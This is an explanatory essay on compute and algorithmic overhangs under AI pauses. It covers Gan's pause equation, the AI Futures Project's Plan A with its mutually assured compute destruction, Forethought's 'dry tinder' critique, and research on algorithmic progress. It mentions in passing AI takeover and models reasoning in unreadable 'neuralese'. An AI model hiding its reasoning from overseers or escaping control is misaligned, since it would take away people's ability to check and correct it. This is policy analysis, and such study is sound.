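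Gan's equation for the dates after such a pause is

e^(γt_p) = e^(γt_0) + e^(γz)(e^(γδ) − 1).

- t_0 is the month in which AI would reach a given level of capability without a pause, counting from the start of the climb.
- t_p is the month in which it reaches the same level with a pause.
- z is the month in which the pause begins.
- δ is the length of the pause in months.
- γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, meaning the speed of research that the available compute allows at a given level of capability.
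- e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

Each level of capability requires a certain amount of accumulated research. The last term of the equation is the research that developers miss during the pause. They have to make it up before they can reach any later level, but they have more compute to do it with.

Gan bases the scenario on a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A. Without a pause, the climb takes 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. γ is therefore ln 2 / 12 per month, and e^(γt) equals 2^(t/12).

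If a 12-month pause comes at the start of the climb (z = 0), the right-hand side of the equation is 2^(18/12) + 2^(12/12) − 1, or about 3.83. Solving for t_p gives month 23.2. The pause therefore delays the end of the climb by only 5.2 months, a figure Gan also reports. Once research restarts, the climb takes 11.2 months instead of 18.

With a 60-month pause, the right-hand side is about 33.8 and t_p is just under 61 months, so the whole climb takes about one month. The second half of the capability range takes about a week, compared with three months at full speed. Gan doesn't publish this case, but it follows directly from the formula and the scenario's values. For a 36-month pause, the same calculation puts the end at month 39.6, which matches the date in Gan's companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

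The five-year pause still delays the end of the climb by 43 months, but people would have only about a month to respond to changes that would otherwise have taken a year and a half. Gan separately calculates how this affects the risk of catastrophe.

The result depends heavily on how fast compute grows. Gan's six-month doubling time comes from the long-run trend in training compute. The world's stock of AI computing power has recently doubled more slowly, about every nine months. The table below applies Gan's formula to both rates and to a pause in which compute doesn't grow, assuming that the climb would take 18 months without a pause. Each entry gives the length of the climb after the pause and, in brackets, how much the pause delays the end of the climb.

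| Pause at the start | Compute doubles every 6 months | Compute doubles every 9 months | Compute does not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11.2 months (5.2 late) | 12.7 months (6.7 late) | 18 months (12 late) |
| 36 months | 3.6 months (21.6 late) | 5.8 months (23.8 late) | 18 months (36 late) |
| 60 months | 1.0 month (43.0 late) | 2.5 months (44.5 late) | 18 months (60 late) |

The last column shows the resumption model. As γ approaches zero, e^(γt) approaches 1 + γt, and the equation reduces to t_p = t_0 + δ, so every later level of capability is delayed by the full length of the pause. The acceleration in the other columns comes entirely from compute that accumulates while research is paused, so there is no acceleration if the freeze also stops compute from growing.

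An intermediate case is a five-year freeze on research and on better chips, during which factories keep making existing designs at a constant rate. Compute would grow roughly fourfold during the freeze, which is only one year's growth in Gan's scenario. If compute then immediately resumed doubling every six months, the climb would take 11.2 months, as it does after a 12-month pause, and would end about 53 months late.

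The one-month climb is probably too short, even if chips keep improving. After 60 months of doubling every six months, researchers would have about a thousand times as much compute as before. Gan's model assumes they could use all of it immediately and that quadrupling compute would still double their speed. Stein-Perlman's argument about practice applies much more strongly here, because he was concerned about a single tenfold increase in training run size, and this would be a thousandfold increase with no intermediate steps. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many chips are available. Modest amounts of extra compute probably speed up research roughly as Gan assumes, so the figures for a 12-month pause are more believable than those for a five-year pause.

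Developers with more compute would not have to go faster. Gan shows that after a one-year pause, a company could follow its original 18-month schedule exactly by using one eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research or serving customers. Officials who lifted a freeze deliberately could require companies to keep to the original schedule. If the freeze collapsed, a company that kept to that schedule would have to trust its rivals to do the same.

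## Unused computing power when AI development is frozen but chips are not

When governments halt AI research or large training runs but let the chip industry carry on, the argument that a freeze stores up danger has four premises:

- Chips keep accumulating while AI development stands still.
- Their owners can turn them to frontier AI quickly.
- AI progress is faster with more chips.
- The restriction ends abruptly, before officials can release the chips in stages.

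All four conditions have to hold. A compute overhang is much less dangerous if, for example, demand for chips collapses during the freeze or officials can release the chips a few at a time.

### The argument in 2023

In a 2023 essay against a pause, Nora Belrose considered what governments would realistically agree to. Most proposals at the time covered AI software and left out chip research. Belrose thought governments would find chips much harder to restrict, because graphics processors are also used in consumer electronics and have many commercial and scientific uses. The computing power that a dollar buys had doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years.

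Belrose worried that a sudden release would harm safety research. Researchers align AI systems by watching a model's behavior, correcting it and trying again. When capability grows gradually, they can use one generation of models to help align the next, but after a jump they may get only one attempt. Belrose attributed almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to such jumps. Without a pause, Belrose expected gradual progress, because each additional unit of training compute brings a smaller gain. Lifting the pause in stages would help somewhat, but Belrose doubted that politicians would manage it.

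Matthew Barnett, writing in the same debate, also expected capabilities to leap almost overnight after a pause, and by more the longer it lasted. Barnett thought governments would foresee this leap and might therefore keep extending the pause, perhaps forever, or lift it only very slowly. Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance of legal limits with no fixed end date that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years.

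If Barnett is right about how governments would react, the main danger is that the freeze breaks down, because more chips would have accumulated while officials kept extending it out of fear.

Belrose's sixteenfold figure looks low today because it covers only gains in computing power per dollar and leaves out growth in spending. Ten years at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year would multiply the stock of AI computing power by about 14,000. But spending on AI chips could hardly grow fast enough to sustain that rate for a decade, especially if developers could not use the chips to build better models.

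### Whether chips would keep accumulating

A pause would weaken the demand for better chips, as Heninger noted. A 2024 forum post, *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, makes the same point about almost everything else that drives AI progress, including chip factories, better algorithms, and the software that runs large training jobs. Fewer people would enter the field. Much of this work also has to happen in a particular order, so it might take nearly as long after a pause as it would have without one.

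The post also argues that an overhang leaves alignment researchers with less time only if it substantially shortens the final climb to superintelligence. Suppose that climb would take two years without a pause, and that researchers learn most about alignment during those two years. If developers needed two years to put all their extra chips to use, researchers would have as long with the most advanced models as they would have had without a pause, plus the pause itself. To do much harm, the overhang would have to be used up within months, or a year at most, and the author doubts that anyone could use up a sizable overhang that quickly.

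The evidence for this doubt is weaker than the argument for it. The author cites the 2023 chip shortage as evidence that a pause wouldn't remove every obstacle at once. But the shortage suggests that chips were the main obstacle, and a stockpile would remove it.

How far demand for chips would fall depends on what governments ban. If they banned only the largest training runs, companies would still need chips to sell access to existing models. A ban on all AI research would reduce demand more, since customers would have less use for new hardware if the models never improved. The author concedes that a sharp jump would be less surprising if a pause held back one input while the others continued. The best-known plan of 2026 comes close to this, since it slows AI software while deliberately building more chips.

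### How quickly owners could switch their chips

Before the present boom, a developer could typically rent existing chips within days, but buying tens of thousands took around half a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Meta, for example, waited six months for 10,000 additional chips for one of its clusters.

A company that already runs a large data centre faces neither delay. It can move chips from its customers to its researchers, though it loses the revenue from those customers. After a freeze collapses, this might be the only quick option, because other owners would want their chips for themselves and could stop renting them out.

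*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their compute and limit the share that goes to capability research. It estimates that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capability research before any restriction. If the company obeyed the cap and later returned to 64 per cent, its research compute would more than quadruple without any new chips. Larsen and Dean, who also co-wrote Plan A, consider a year too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

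The premise that the freeze ends abruptly is harder to assess. Stein-Perlman's article for AI Impacts lists as an open question whether a limit on training runs would end in a sudden reversal or a gradual relaxation. If a freeze collapses, the speed depends on how it breaks down. A country that withdraws openly can use its whole stock of chips at once, and its rivals may soon do the same. If enforcement weakens over several years, chips move into frontier training a few at a time, which is much closer to the staged release officials would have chosen.

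### Plan A

In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which presents Plan A as a year-by-year scenario of the world under an agreement between the United States and China. The agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends the plan but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that in the story, America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and sometimes tries to thwart it.

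According to Gan's summary, the two countries make their deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters.

The deal slows software progress from about 2030, well before the full pause. Companies can still study new algorithms, but they must publish what they find, and a Consortium decides which methods are too dangerous to use. Capability rises mainly because compute grows. Since all research is public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

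More compute can make AI safer by letting developers use methods that are wasteful but easier to check. A developer with plenty of chips can reach a given level of capability with a large, inefficient model that reasons in words people can read. With few chips, the developer may need a smaller model that reasons in internal numbers nobody can follow, which AI researchers call "neuralese".

A forum reply, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan covers inspection and deterrence in detail but has almost nothing on how the parties would make decisions. The plan's dates are also becoming less realistic. Lifland and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote Plan A, now expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, two years before the deal in the scenario. The plan's 2033 and 2040 figures are therefore better read as the results of three and ten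 years of accumulation than as forecasts for those years.

### The "dry tinder" critique

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the main objection the same month in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The paper compares the plan to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden structures to study the fire. If anyone lost control of the fire, it would spread much faster than before.

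A software intelligence explosion is rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI software without needing more chips. Better software makes the AI systems better researchers, and they then improve the software faster. Plan A would halt software progress just before this process takes off, while the chips that could speed it up would keep accumulating.

Forethought takes its estimate of the stockpile from one of the plan's own supplements. Compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, which is fivefold each year. From 2034 to 2040 it grows by only 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. The total increase follows from adding these up:

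- By the start of 2033, three years at 0.7 give 2.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly 100 times the original compute.
- By 2040, one more year at 0.7 and six years at 0.2 add another 1.9, for a total of roughly 10,000 times.

The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A 100-fold increase is two tenfold increases, so an explosion in 2033 would be 25 times as fast as one in 2030. Four tenfold increases by 2040 would make it 5⁴, or 625, times as fast, which Forethought rounds to 600. If the explosion would have taken a year in 2030, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

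The stockpile includes banned methods as well as chips. Under Plan A's publication rule, everyone would know the methods that the Consortium had banned, so a country that broke the deal could start using them almost immediately. In 2030 only a few projects could set off an intelligence explosion, but more and more companies and countries would acquire the necessary chips and knowledge over the following decade.

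### How much depends on one exponent

The estimate of fivefold speed for tenfold compute can be written as a power law:

speed of progress ∝ computeᵉ.

A fivefold speedup from ten times the compute corresponds to an exponent e of about 0.7. In Gan's model, quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so the exponent is 0.5. With that exponent, 100 times the compute makes research 10 times as fast, and 10,000 times the compute makes it 100 times as fast. The table compares these results with those for an exponent of 0.3, included only to show the pattern.

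| Exponent | Speed-up with 100 times the compute | Length of a one-year explosion | Speed-up with 10,000 times the compute | Length of a one-year explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (Forethought) | 25 | 15 days | 625 | 14 hours |
| 0.5 (Gan) | 10 | 37 days | 100 | 3.7 days |
| 0.3 | 4 | 3 months | 16 | 23 days |

A fairly small disagreement about the exponent makes a large difference in practice. With 100 times the compute, governments would have about two weeks on one assumption and five weeks on the other. The gap between the two speed-ups also grows with the stockpile, from a factor of 2.5 after a 100-fold increase to more than 6 after a 10,000-fold increase.

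Nobody knows which exponent is right. Gan lists 0.5 as an assumption, and the fivefold figure is also an estimate. How companies use two or three times as much compute today is only weak evidence about a 10,000-fold increase. The exponent may well fall as the stock grows, because researchers run their most useful experiments first.

The compute forecast is uncertain too. Fivefold annual growth is about twice the recent rate, although it may be reasonable if AI and robots help build factories. If compute grew 2.6-fold a year instead, it would be about 18 times as large after three years. The explosion would then be about seven times as fast with an exponent of 0.7, or four times as fast with 0.5. That would still be a serious acceleration, but a year of progress would take between seven weeks and three months rather than two weeks.

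### What more chips cannot speed up

The times in the table also leave out time spent waiting for one experiment's result before starting another that depends on it, which extra chips can't shorten. If this waiting makes up a tenth of a one-year explosion, the explosion can't take less than 36.5 days. With an exponent of 0.7, it would take about 50 days instead of 15 with 100 times the compute, and about 37 days instead of 14 hours with 10,000 times the compute. The exponent also matters much less. With Gan's value of 0.5, the explosion would take 69 days with 100 times the compute and 40 days with 10,000 times.

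The one-tenth share is only an example, and AI researchers would have strong reasons to redesign their work to reduce waiting. They might learn from shorter experiments or run many alternatives at once. But to compress a year into a day, they would have to remove nearly all the waiting almost immediately, before they could test whether their new methods worked. An explosion lasting weeks, though still frighteningly fast, is therefore more plausible than one lasting hours.

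Forethought points out that a breakdown of Plan A might cause a software intelligence explosion that would never have happened without the plan. Some people doubt that such an explosion would happen at all, because researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers with too few chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. A large stock of chips would shorten that wait.

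A related obstacle is that some algorithms bring large gains only when developers train on a lot of compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a design might improve efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. Part of what looks like software progress would then come from growing compute, and progress would slow if compute stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect on an intelligence explosion is probably small, because AI companies seem to measure their software progress every few months and compute doesn't grow enough in that time to distort the figures much. After several years of Plan A, developers would have plenty of compute, so these algorithms would add to the acceleration.

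### Less time to respond while the deal still holds

Growing compute could also weaken an agreement before anyone breaks it. Forethought fears that a country might resume development because it suspects others of doing so and expects to lose everything if they finish first. The temptation is stronger if a rival could reach superintelligence within a week of starting.

Gan models how the time to respond shrinks. In the main example, one country is six months behind the leader when both pause. If it secretly resumed on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it did so after both had kept the agreement for two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have much more compute to close the same gap.

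With less time to respond, each country has to monitor the other more closely, which costs money. In the example, the agreement stops being worth its cost once the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement would last until month 32. Plan A's full pause is supposed to last 60 months.

The follower also catches up faster if the two countries are more alike. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Plan A would make the two countries more alike. By 2040 the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's compute and China 20 per cent, and both would have access to the same published research. Forethought regards this as a separate drawback, since China would be in a much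 stronger position if the deal collapsed into a race.

These results come from an illustrative model, and Gan had to assume how much each government values an agreement, so the exact months mean little. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because a rival with more compute can close a fixed gap sooner.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A designs its agreement around this problem. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada, next to the United States. American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need messages from the United States. If either country broke the deal, the other could stop the messages and destroy the data centres. This arrangement is called mutually assured compute destruction, by analogy with the nuclear balance of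 the Cold War.

Each country would keep a reserve of chips outside the other's reach, with shares similar to those before the deal. If the arrangement worked, a breakdown would eliminate most of the compute overhang and return both countries to roughly their original positions, except that they would still have everything they had learned about algorithms.

The plan's designers hope nobody would need to bomb anything. The United States couldn't defend data centres in Mongolia against China, so if it left the deal, it would destroy them itself rather than let China capture them. China would do the same to data centres in Canada.

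Forethought doubts that this would work. Detection and destruction would both have to be faster than the intelligence explosion, and a delay of a few days might be too long. How serious this concern is depends heavily on the estimates above. Governments would have no time to confer during a 14-hour explosion, but would have time for several meetings and an ultimatum if it took five weeks. Geography would also make the threat harder to carry out with more than two powers. If Europe reached the frontier, neither the United States nor China alone could easily threaten all of its data centres, so each would have to rely on its rival to act.

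The more serious doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, neither side attacks because it knows the other would strike back. The same fear of retaliation would undermine Plan A, which depends on China destroying American data centres if the United States breaks the deal. China would hesitate because it would then lose its own.

China would have other reasons to hesitate. The economic damage would be immediate and certain. Destruction would also leave China worse off in the race. Its compute would fall from roughly half of America's to a tenth, because it would hold only 8 per cent of the world's reserve chips and the United States 80 per cent. Destroying only data centres would not be enough, because the United States could soon replace them if its chip factories and the robots that build those factories survived. China would have to destroy most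 of the American physical economy and accept the loss of its own.

A leader would do this only if they firmly believed that a fast intelligence explosion threatened everyone, including the country that started it. A later president might not share that belief. Forethought notes that NVIDIA has already lobbied successfully against export controls, which cost it far less than losing its factories would.

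One suggested remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could wreck much of the world economy before anyone could intervene. Governments would also have to give AI systems control of weapons under an agreement that exists because they don't yet trust AI.

The threat is believable for data centres that both countries have deliberately built in exposed places, especially if their owners are prepared to wreck them. It is much less believable for factories and robots. Plan A therefore seems more likely to delay a rebound than to prevent one, since a country that kept its factories could start rebuilding its stock of chips.

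### Freezing chips and letting software improve

Forethought suggests that governments ban new AI chips and new chip factories instead of freezing AI development. Capability would then rise slowly through better software. If the agreement collapsed, there would be no stockpile of extra chips, so an intelligence explosion would be slower and fewer projects could start one.

In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, a contributor to the scenario proposed something similar, called Plan A*. Algorithmic progress would continue, but scarce compute would slow it because researchers need chips for experiments. The contributor thought restricting the compute supply alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Another reader pointed out that an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms would be much more dangerous under Plan A, because everyone would have enormous amounts of compute to run it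 on.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* offers some support for this view. In the model, a takeoff begins when AI reaches a fixed level of capability. Developers can reach that level with many chips and crude software or with fewer chips and better software, so reducing one overhang increases another. The speed of the takeoff depends most on the software improvements still available, because there are many of them and AI can make them quickly. A world that reaches the level with many chips and crude software has more of these improvements left. Some of the model's numbers are arbitrary, so it illustrates a mechanism but can't show how large the effect would be.

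Part of the case for Plan A's approach is that it helps keep AI reasoning readable. If chips are scarce, developers have to get more out of each one, and neuralese, which is reasoning that humans can't read, may be among the most efficient ways to do that. Forethought accepts that raising capability with chips is probably safer for this reason and calls it "a big deal". But researchers will eventually have to learn to align systems that use neuralese, perhaps with help from the safer models they already have.

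Chips are also easier to control than ideas, since a better algorithm can spread to projects hidden from inspectors. Forethought thinks better security would reduce this risk, as would favouring algorithms that work well only on large clusters or specialised chips that secret projects don't have.

Since nobody yet knows which approach is safer, Forethought recommends starting with the one that is easier to abandon. Governments that let software advance first could later allow more chips, although new factories would take time to build. If they let chip production grow first and then found that they couldn't verify the agreement, they would have to destroy valuable data centres and factories, which the owners would fiercely resist.

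This is a good argument for not building chips too early, but software progress is also hard to reverse. Governments can dismantle data centres, but if they let software advance for five years and then discovered that secret projects were using the published algorithms, they could not take those algorithms back. Forethought tentatively leans towards starting with software and remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

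## Algorithms that accumulate when chips are frozen but research is not

Under a freeze on chips that leaves research alone, such as Knaan Harpaz's moratorium, researchers would keep looking for ways to get more out of the chips they had. They would use some of their methods in new models right away. Other methods would be unusable until more hardware was available, and only these can form an overhang.

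### How better methods stretch a fixed stock of chips

A method that halves the compute required for a given capability doubles what the same chips can do. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts this as a formula:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

If the compute needed for a given result halves every year for ten years, algorithms become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as efficient. A stock of chips that never grew would then do as much as about 1,000 times as many chips running the original methods. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would achieve what takes about 10²⁷ FLOP today.

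The gain from a decade of research depends heavily on how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance halves. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of this halving time, which range from six to eight months. At eight months, a decade brings fifteen halvings and a gain of about 33,000-fold. Epoch AI guesses that the compute requirement is now falling about tenfold a year, with anything from twofold to fiftyfold plausible. These rates are a poor basis for decade-long projections, since ten years at tenfold a year would make chips ten billion times as productive.

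The estimates are also shaky because companies often don't publish how much compute they used, and few benchmarks stay useful for long. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold annual progress would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs look, and suggests that much of the gain came from better training data and from methods that help more as compute grows.

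Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, held compute fixed and trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from various years between 2019 and 2025. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, which means the compute needed nearly halved each year. However, the people who produced these recipes and data had more chips to experiment with each year, which they would not have in a chip freeze.

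### Whether research would keep its pace

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers need to develop a better method. Barnett, who works at MIRI, catalogued 36 innovations used in two well-documented open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All 36 concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and noted how powerful the hardware was. Developing the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight processors. Nine of the innovations needed negligible compute, mostly because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and can be tested without a full training run.

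Barnett then counted how many of the innovations could have been developed under various compute limits. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The catalogue also helps explain why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training. None of the 36 innovations took as much as 10²⁴ FLOP, even counting all of a paper's experiments. Two thirds took less than 10²² FLOP, the level below which MIRI's draft requires neither approval nor inspectors.

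A chip freeze would be much looser than the caps Barnett studied, since companies would keep the chips they already owned. But the count of surviving innovations is probably too optimistic. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and often the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. The count also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, so half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the progress. However, researchers who were short of chips would use them more carefully and abandon weak ideas sooner.

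A fixed stock of chips might also become a tighter constraint over time. Barnett found that, among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the number of operations used to develop them rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028 and about 10²⁸ in 2038. The latter would occupy 100,000 H100s at full speed for three years. The trend won't continue that way in a freeze, because it partly reflects researchers using whatever compute they had. But even if some methods took little compute to discover in 2017, the next ones may take more.

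Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the effect of scarce compute directly. In their equation,

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ,

A is the efficiency of AI methods and E is the compute available for experiments. β measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as methods get better, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. When E grows by a constant percentage each year, A eventually does too, and if E's growth rate halves, A's does as well. If E stops growing, methods still improve, but the percentage improvement shrinks each year.

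Whitfill and colleagues don't work out the case of a complete chip freeze, but their equation gives the answer for any given value of β. The last two rows of the table assume a starting rate of one halving a year, with experimental compute held constant from then on.

| Algorithmic progress during a ten-year chip freeze | How many times as much work the same chips do |
|---|---|
| The requirement halves every 8 months throughout | 33,000 |
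| The requirement halves every year throughout | 1,000 |
| Progress starts at one halving a year, then slows (β = 0.5) | 20 |
| Progress starts at one halving a year, then slows (β = 1) | 8 |

The values of β are only examples, but the gap between 1,000 and 8 shows how much the result depends on whether research needs a growing supply of chips. The equation may overstate that need because it treats experiments as the only bottleneck and leaves out the number and skill of researchers. It therefore assumes that a software intelligence explosion can't happen, although METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research.

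Small-scale work, at least, continues when the hardware stays the same. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people race to train a small language model to a set standard on eight H100s. They set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, according to *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*. But contestants could borrow ideas from a field whose compute was growing quickly.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

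*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reason to doubt that a fixed stock of chips would keep becoming more productive at the old rate. It starts from an earlier estimate that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and investigates which inventions were responsible.

First they removed modern components from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain, including the switch to the transformer from an older design, the LSTM, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain.

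Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this widening gap to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that switching to transformers had cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data cut it by a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes made up 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of a 3,360-fold total gain in efficiency. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be about 20-fold.

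On this account, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from a few old ideas that became more valuable as developers bought more chips. A freeze on chips would stop that source of progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses figures from an earlier version of the study, calculates that efficiency doubled about every 13 months between 2017 and 2025 if training runs are held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with about every seven months with growing compute. Doubling every 13 months would still bring a 600-fold gain in ten years. But nearly all of the measured gain came from the switch to transformers, so the gain during a freeze might be much smaller unless somebody made another discovery of that size.

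The evidence has weaknesses. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the conclusions extend to 10²³. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test better data or post-training, the later stages in which models learn to reason and follow instructions. Capabilities have recently improved a great deal without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

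Davidson's argument that scale barely distorts companies' own figures depends on comparisons over short periods. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP the next. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company had tried the new methods at the old scale, it might have measured a 2.5-fold gain.

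This difference is small over an intelligence explosion that lasts a year or so, but it compounds over a ten-year freeze. Ten years at 3.3-fold a year would give a gain of about 170,000-fold, and ten years at 2.5-fold a year would give about 9,500-fold. The true difference could be larger, because without a freeze, a method discovered in the first year would have benefited from ten years of compute growth rather than one.

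People also disagree about whether researchers need large amounts of compute to discover such methods or only to benefit from them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that DeepSeek's most valuable innovations work best at scale. A reader of the LessWrong copy objected that the three largest advances it discusses all began in tiny experiments. Barnett's figure for the transformer supports the objection. Its inventors needed 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop it, and the several-hundredfold gain appeared only in training runs hundreds of times larger than all their experiments combined.

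The transformer looked good at small scale, though, and other methods may not. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some could make small models worse, so researchers would have to risk a large training run to find out whether they helped at scale. After ten years on frozen hardware, researchers might have many promising ideas but know little about which ones worked.

### Ideas used at once and ideas that wait

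Suppose better algorithms make chips 1,000 times as productive over ten years, and developers use every improvement as it arrives. There would be no algorithmic overhang, but the freeze would have failed to keep dangerous AI expensive.

Researchers would have to postpone an idea only if it needed more compute than anyone could assemble, and at first few ideas would. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 could perform about 10²⁸ operations in 100 days at 60 per cent of their full speed. That is roughly 100 times as many as in the largest training runs today, which Forethought puts at 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies that pooled chips, or took them away from customers, could therefore test and use many larger-scale methods without new hardware. A freeze that also capped training runs would delay more ideas.

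Unused ideas can also build up under much milder restrictions. OpenAI has proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable their pretrained models may become. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that companies held back by such a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train. They would then have those methods ready when the limit rose.

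An algorithmic overhang left by a chip freeze would usually take effect slowly, because the new algorithms would need more chips to show their advantage. From experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, Epoch AI reads off a 6.3-fold efficiency advantage for the transformer at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10¹⁶, which means the advantage grows about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose researchers shelve a design with the same property because, on frozen hardware, it is only as good as the one they already use. If the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year after the freeze, as it did recently, it takes 2.4 years to grow tenfold. By then the shelved design is 2.6 times as efficient as the old one, which adds about 50 per cent a year to effective compute. This acceleration is real but gradual, and ideas as important as the transformer are rare.

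Some missed ideas would also become easier to find as training runs grew. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer. Even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM perhaps 100-fold, so researchers could hardly overlook it. Similarly, an idea that would save a factor of three today might save a factor of 100 in larger training runs later. Researchers might therefore make up part of the lost progress faster than they would have made it originally, even where no unused algorithms had accumulated. This is one of the better arguments for some catch-up after a chip freeze, although it too depends on how quickly the chips return.

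A chip freeze that broke down through cheating would be more dangerous in one respect. If ten years of research have improved methods so much that cheats need only a cluster small enough to hide, they don't have to wait for the world's stock of chips to recover.

### How suddenly software progress can change pace

All of these calculations assume fairly smooth progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives figures that suggest otherwise. It reports the pretraining loss of models back to GPT-3.5 on text from OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before.

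*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that loss on a logarithmic scale fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

One explanation resembles the release of a small overhang. The LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, the company fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements together, and then used its existing compute for a few larger runs. If so, the old trend understated how much progress researchers were making, because most of it had not yet reached a finished model.

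This account is plausible but not established. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but notes the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, though OpenAI admits that the test text was a small sample.

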